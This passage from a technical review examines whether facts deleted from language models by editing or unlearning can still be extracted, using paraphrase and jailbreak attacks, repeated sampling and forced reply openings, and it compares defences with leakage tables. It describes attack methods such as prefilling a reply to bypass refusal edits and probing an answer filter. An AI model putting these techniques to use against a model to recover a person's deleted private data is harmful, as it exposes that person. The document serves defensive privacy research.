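In the image study, training on reworded questions reduced leakage without much damage to the model. Patil and colleagues trained Fact Erasure on easy rewordings of each question, which only added an irrelevant opening phrase, then attacked the edited model with three kinds of rewording.

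| Attacker's questions | Fact Erasure | With easy rewordings added |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant opening phrase | 35.3% | 11.2% |
| Dipper paraphrase | 36.7% | 18.6% |
| Jailbreak prompt | 46.3% | 26.2% |

Leakage fell by about two-thirds on questions like those in training and by almost half on Dipper paraphrases, which were not used in the edit. Damage to random and neighbouring facts rose by less than one percentage point. The study's other, lower figures for jailbreak prompts also show a large drop. Training on altered images transferred less well, working only when the attacker altered them in the same way as the developer.

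The editing method may explain the contrast with the 2023 results. In standard ROME, the objective cannot change the key that triggers an edit, so extra paraphrases can influence only the value the layer returns. They cannot help if an attacker's wording changes the key. Fine-tuning can adjust both, so the model can learn to apply the edit to a wider range of inputs. This explanation would fit the results on LLaVA and on GPT-J with constrained fine-tuning, but no experiment has isolated the effect of the editing method.

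*Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) gives some support to this account. It reports that the internal keys used by methods like ROME are "both sensitive and unspecific". They change too much when the wording changes, so an edit can miss a paraphrase, and they are too similar to the keys of other subjects, so an edit can affect those subjects as well. The paper proposes training a small extra component, the Robust Edit Pathway, to supply separate keys for edits. In tests of one fact at a time, this made several methods more robust without lowering their success rate. A developer would still need to run a 20-guess attack to know how much less such an edit leaks.

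### The price of a stronger edit

Patil and colleagues found that more aggressive edits made the Input Rephrasing defence work against new paraphrases. But these edits also did more harm to the model's accuracy on other facts, changing it by 4.7 points on random facts and 27.8 points on neighbouring ones, compared with 0.7 and 6.2 in the main ROME experiment. In Ms Marden's case, such an edit could make the model wrong about more than a quarter of the other people it had correctly placed in Leeds, assuming it was right about nearly all of them at first.

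The paper does not give the attack's success rate for that run. In the appendix it refers to, the nearest damage figures are 4.25 and 26.95 points, for constrained fine-tuning with paraphrases, the edit with 13.1% leakage. Even then, the Head Projection attack recovered 46.9% of the answers from the middle layers.

A developer can choose between edits using a weight λ, which sets how much a point of damage matters compared with a point of attack success. The table includes only the deletion edits to GPT-J that have the lowest weighted total of damage and attack success for some value of λ. The totals use CounterFact, the rephrasing attack and damage to neighbours.

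| Edit | Recovered by paraphrases | Damage to neighbours | Points of leakage removed per extra point of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit with no effect | 75.8% | 0.0 | n/a |
| MEMIT, Empty Response | 49.3% | 1.0 | 26 |
| ROME, Empty Response | 29.0% | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| ROME, Fact Erasure | 22.8% | 8.7 | 1.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, Input Rephrasing defence | 13.1% | 27.0 | 0.5 |

Edits that do a little damage can remove a lot of leakage, but accepting more damage reduces leakage only slightly further. With λ at 2, ROME with Empty Response is the best choice. The most aggressive edit is worthwhile only when λ is below about 0.5, meaning the developer would accept more than about two points of damage to remove one point of leakage.

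These choices would change if the attacker had the weights. Max-Entropy with ROME is not in the table because its black-box leakage is too high for the damage it does. However, the stronger white-box attack succeeds only 2.4% of the time against it, compared with 37.7% against Empty Response, while damage to neighbours is 2.5 points higher. A company that releases its model openly would probably accept the extra damage.

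The damage figures also come from making one edit at a time. *REVS* retested both middle-layer defences on private data, removing 50 to 100 secrets together. The methods targeted the two rarest tokens in each secret. The removal score is 100 if at least one of these tokens is outside the model's 100 most probable tokens, and lower if both are still among them. The retention score is the percentage of other memorised secrets that the model could still reproduce.

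| Edit | Llama-3-8B, emails: removal / retention | Llama-3-8B, social security numbers: removal / retention | GPT-J, emails: removal / retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head Projection defence | 64 / 20 | 3 / 4 | 83 / 76 |
| Max-Entropy defence | 70 / 20 | 5 / 1 | 35 / 58 |
| REVS | 60 / 66 | 99 / 82 | 97 / 69 |

These results are averages over six random splits of the data. On Llama-3-8B, both older defences destroyed at least four-fifths of the secrets that the model should have kept, and with social security numbers they barely removed the targets. Ashuach and colleagues tuned every method's settings, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, although they were comparing the older defences with their own method, REVS. REVS also removed more at the expense of other secrets. Stronger edits could achieve perfect removal of the targeted email addresses, but the model then retained fewer of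 the others.

This damage does not show up on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where Llama-3-8B scored 62.2% before the email edits and 62.1% after either defence. A developer removing Ms Marden's address therefore needs to check other people's addresses as well.

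## Can training on leaked answers or stricter decoding close the gap?

The Input Rephrasing defence failed because the developer chose five sentences in advance and the attacker used others. A developer could instead look for what the model still leaks and train on that. Reisizadeh and colleagues' unlearning method, RULE (Robust Unlearning under LEak@k), does this. After RULE, a model with one billion weights revealed the answers to only 4.1% of the TOFU questions when it gave 128 replies to each. However, they tested it on the questions used in training, so it may not withstand an attacker who rewords them.

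### How RULE works

RULE starts with a model that has already been through an ordinary unlearning method, then repeats three steps:

1. Sample several replies to each question in the forget set.
2. Compare each reply with the true answer and keep those that reveal it.
3. Add these replies to the forget set and run the unlearning method again.

If x is a question, y its true answer and ŷ a sampled reply, the enlarged forget set is

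$$\tilde{S}_f = S_f \cup \{(x,\hat{y}) : \text{score}(\hat{y},y)\ge\tau\}$$

where τ is the score at which a reply counts as a leak. Suppose the forget set contains the answer "Ilse Marden lives in Leeds". Ordinary unlearning makes that sentence unlikely, but the model may still reply "Her home is a flat in Leeds". RULE finds the second sentence by sampling and trains against it too. A fixed forget set would include it only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

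On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues ran three rounds. In each, they sampled 20 replies to every forget question and 5 to every retain question. They picked out the correct replies with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. Correct replies to retain questions went into the retain set, which probably helped the model keep its other knowledge.

### Two other ways to change what a model samples

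Partial Model Collapse (PMC), from Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, also trains on sampled replies, but it uses them as examples to follow. For each forget question, PMC samples several replies and trains the model towards the one with the highest reward:

$$r(x) = 1 - \text{ROUGE-L}(x, y)$$

Here x is a sampled reply, y is the answer the model gave before unlearning, and ROUGE-L measures their word overlap. If the original answer was "Tomas Reyl plays the cello", PMC favours the reply that shares the fewest words with it. Over many rounds, the model's replies collapse onto a few that look nothing like the original. The method does not need the true answer, which is useful when a developer no longer has the private data.

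The replies that remain may be invented facts, gibberish or statements such as "The answer is not available". An empty reply shares no words with the original, so it also earns the full reward. Llama-3.2-3B quickly learned to give empty replies to the forget questions.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn proposed NPO+ENT in 2024. It adds a penalty to NPO equal to the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, averaged over the reply. Training lowers this entropy, so the model's replies vary less, whereas the Max-Entropy defence for edits raises entropy in the middle layers. Lowering the output entropy reduces rare leaks if the model's most likely answer is wrong, but makes the leak more frequent if that answer is still "Leeds".

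### Results on TOFU

The table gives leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k replies, with temperature and top-p both set to 1. The last column gives the average share of correct replies about the authors the model was meant to remember.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
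| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

With 128 replies to each of the 400 questions, an attacker would see about 306 correct answers from the NPO+ENT model, 60 from the PMC model and 16 from the RULE model. The RULE model also scored best on retained facts.

The entropy penalty did not help in this test, since NPO+ENT leaked slightly more than plain NPO at every k. But Reisizadeh and colleagues trained NPO+ENT with a tenth of the learning rate they list for NPO, so weaker training may explain some of the difference.

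PMC's low retained score is also uncertain. Scholten and colleagues found only small losses on general knowledge tests with their own settings. For example, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 60.4% to 59.2% on MMLU. They also saw accuracy on other facts drop sharply when the replies collapsed, then recover quickly, so the result depends on when training stops.

RULE scored 0.041, far below the 0.622 scored by a model retrained without the 20 authors. RULE therefore suppressed correct guesses as well as memorized facts, and this could reveal the deletion, as with BLUR-NPO.

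The same entailment model chose RULE's training examples and scored the final test. If it misses some wording of an answer, RULE does not train against that wording and the test does not count it as a leak. Using a different judge for the test, or having people read a sample of replies, would be a stronger check.

### Does RULE work on questions it has not seen?

Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report a test of RULE on reworded TOFU questions. Their experiment on news articles comes closest, because it used different questions for training and testing. GPT-4o wrote one training question per passage, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with the MUSE-News test questions. They started RULE from a BLUR-NPO model and sampled 50 replies per question in each round.

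| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| RULE with NPO | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

RULE lowered BLUR-NPO's score with 128 replies from 0.79 to 0.68, but slightly raised its score with one reply. The retained score also fell. The improvement is far smaller than on TOFU, although these scores measure word overlap and can't be compared directly with TOFU's.

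The difference may come from the new questions or from the facts they test. A passage contains many facts and GPT-4o asked about only one, so some test questions probably concerned facts that RULE never trained on. A cleaner experiment would train RULE on the original TOFU questions, then sample replies to new paraphrases of them.

PMC has been tested on paraphrases, but only weakly. Scholten and colleagues included reworded forget questions in their main score, using one greedy reply to each. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B's replies had an overlap of 0.95 with the correct answers on the original questions but only 0.34 on the reworded ones. The same model scored 0.24 before it was trained on the invented authors. Because the reworded questions drew out little knowledge even before unlearning, a low score on them afterward is not strong evidence that unlearning worked.

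In a different test, the researchers sampled 100 replies to each original question, then repeated this while forcing every reply to begin with "The answer is:". PMC leaked little in both cases. A model trained to say "I don't know" leaked little in the first but a great deal in the second, because the forced opening bypassed the refusal. Refusal edits may have the same weakness wherever an attacker can write the start of the model's reply.

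*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the group behind RULE, looks for leaks in the model's hidden states instead of its replies. It trains small decoders to read forgotten answers from those states, then trains the model so that the decoders fail. This did little to prevent leaks under repeated sampling. With 64 replies, the model still leaked 73.7% of the TOFU answers, compared with 84.3% before unlearning and 75.9% for NPO. The paper's introduction claims a reduction of 82.7%, but these figures give about 13%.

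### What it would cost to delete one fact

RULE took about two hours on TOFU, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning. That averages about 18 seconds for each of the 400 questions, but deleting only Ms Marden's city would take longer than 18 seconds. Each round samples about 8,000 replies to forget questions and 18,000 to retain questions. With a single forget question, the developer would still need most of the retain replies, or would have to accept a less thorough check for damage. Running time also grows with model size. PMC took 20 minutes on Llama-3.2-3B and about 200 on Gemma-3-12B, even though the larger model trained for half as many rounds.

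RULE may also add little when the answer is one word. It helps by finding different sentences that reveal the same fact, but every leaking reply to "Ilse Marden lives in the city of" begins with "Leeds", and Fact Erasure already lowers the probability of that word. For a short answer, it would be more useful to search for prompts by generating new paraphrases in each round, keeping those that make the model answer "Leeds", and using them to edit the model again. A fair test would then use paraphrases from a different generator.

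### Edits trained on generated wordings

Some recent editing methods train on automatically generated variants, though mostly to reinforce a new answer rather than to hide an old one. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores updates in memory entries that the model looks up by short sequences of words. A new wording leads the model to different entries, so editing with several wordings updates more of them. After 2,000 edits, adding four generated wordings per fact improved results on unseen paraphrases for three of the four methods tested. The fourth, MoEEdit, did worse on both the original prompts and the paraphrases, much as extra paraphrases often weakened ROME edits.

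*Beyond Binary Edits Robust Multimodal Knowledge Editing with Adversarial Subspace Alignment* (2026) generates variants of an edited fact inside the model. It shifts the fact's internal representation in the direction that most increases the training loss, stops before the meaning changes, and trains the edit to hold there too. This is closer to what an attacker does, because it searches for weak points instead of collecting ordinary rewordings. *EtCon* (2025) has the model write out its reasoning, replaces the final answer with the new fact, and trains on the result.

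No editing method of this kind appears to have been tested by sampling several replies per question. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) defines the usual paraphrase score as the share of reworded prompts for which the new answer is the model's top prediction, so an old answer in second place does not affect the score.

Some tests used in unlearning research are closer to the rephrasing attack. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counts a fact as forgotten only if none of the answers to nine paraphrases reveals it, including when three unrelated questions and answers come first. This raised measured accuracy on the forget set by 6% to 28%, depending on the unlearning method. Accuracy also rose by 17% for the base model, so part of the increase comes from giving any model more chances. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses a similar worst-case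 score.

### Stricter decoding

A provider can also make the replies less random without changing the weights. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage barely rose with the number of replies when top-p was 0.2, whether the temperature was 0.2 or 1. It rose clearly when top-p was 1, even at a temperature of 0.2. On MUSE-News both settings mattered, though top-p mattered more. Accuracy on retained facts hardly changed, so the main drawback is less varied text.

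Arithmetic suggests why top-p has more effect. Suppose an edited model gives "York" a probability of 0.45, "Leeds" 0.30 and five other cities 0.05 each. With top-p at 0.2, "York" is the only token allowed, so "Leeds" can never appear. With a temperature of 0.2 and no top-p limit, "Leeds" still has a probability of about 0.12, and at least one of 20 replies would reveal it 92% of the time. A low temperature works much better against rare leaks. If "York" had 0.60 and "Leeds" 0.02, "Leeds" would appear about once in 24 million replies.

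Strict decoding settings don't help when the deleted answer is the most likely one. The NPO model answered 19% of the TOFU questions correctly under greedy decoding, and strict settings would reveal those answers almost every time. They can also reduce the number of queries the rephrasing attack needs. Once a paraphrase makes "Leeds" the top answer, a single reply reveals it, so the attacker can use the remaining queries on new paraphrases.

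Stricter decoding also requires the provider to control the sampling settings. It gives no protection if the interface lets customers choose temperature and top-p, or against anyone who has downloaded the weights and can sample however they like.

### Query limits and answer filters

Limiting queries caps k, the number of replies an attacker can collect, and helps most when leaks are already rare. Cutting k from 128 to 8 would lower leakage by about two-thirds for the PMC model but only by about a third for the NPO model.

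A query limit would have to be very low to protect an edited fact. If 2% of replies to a question reveal the fact, a provider that wants to keep an attacker's chance of recovering it below 10% can allow only five replies. The 2023 rephrasing attack used 20 queries per fact, no more than an ordinary conversation might contain. Counting repeated questions would not catch an attacker who rewords them, and one person can open several accounts.

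An answer filter checks each reply before the customer sees it. Unlike strict decoding, it can catch a leak regardless of the prompt. The entailment model that RULE uses in training could serve as the filter. It is fairly fast, as Reisizadeh and colleagues scored 80,000 TOFU replies in about 30 minutes, or roughly 0.02 seconds each. A provider with thousands of deleted facts would also need a fast way to find the ones relevant to each reply.

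The filter is awkward for personal data because the provider must keep a record that Ms Marden lives in Leeds in order to block it. The filter must also allow replies about Leeds that don't concern her. If it visibly blocks replies, an attacker can ask the model to repeat "Ilse Marden lives in" followed by each of twenty cities and see which reply is blocked. Blocking every statement about where she lives would prevent this attack, and the provider would no longer need to store the city. But the filter would still have to recognise indirect references to her, and it would give no protection once the weights were public.
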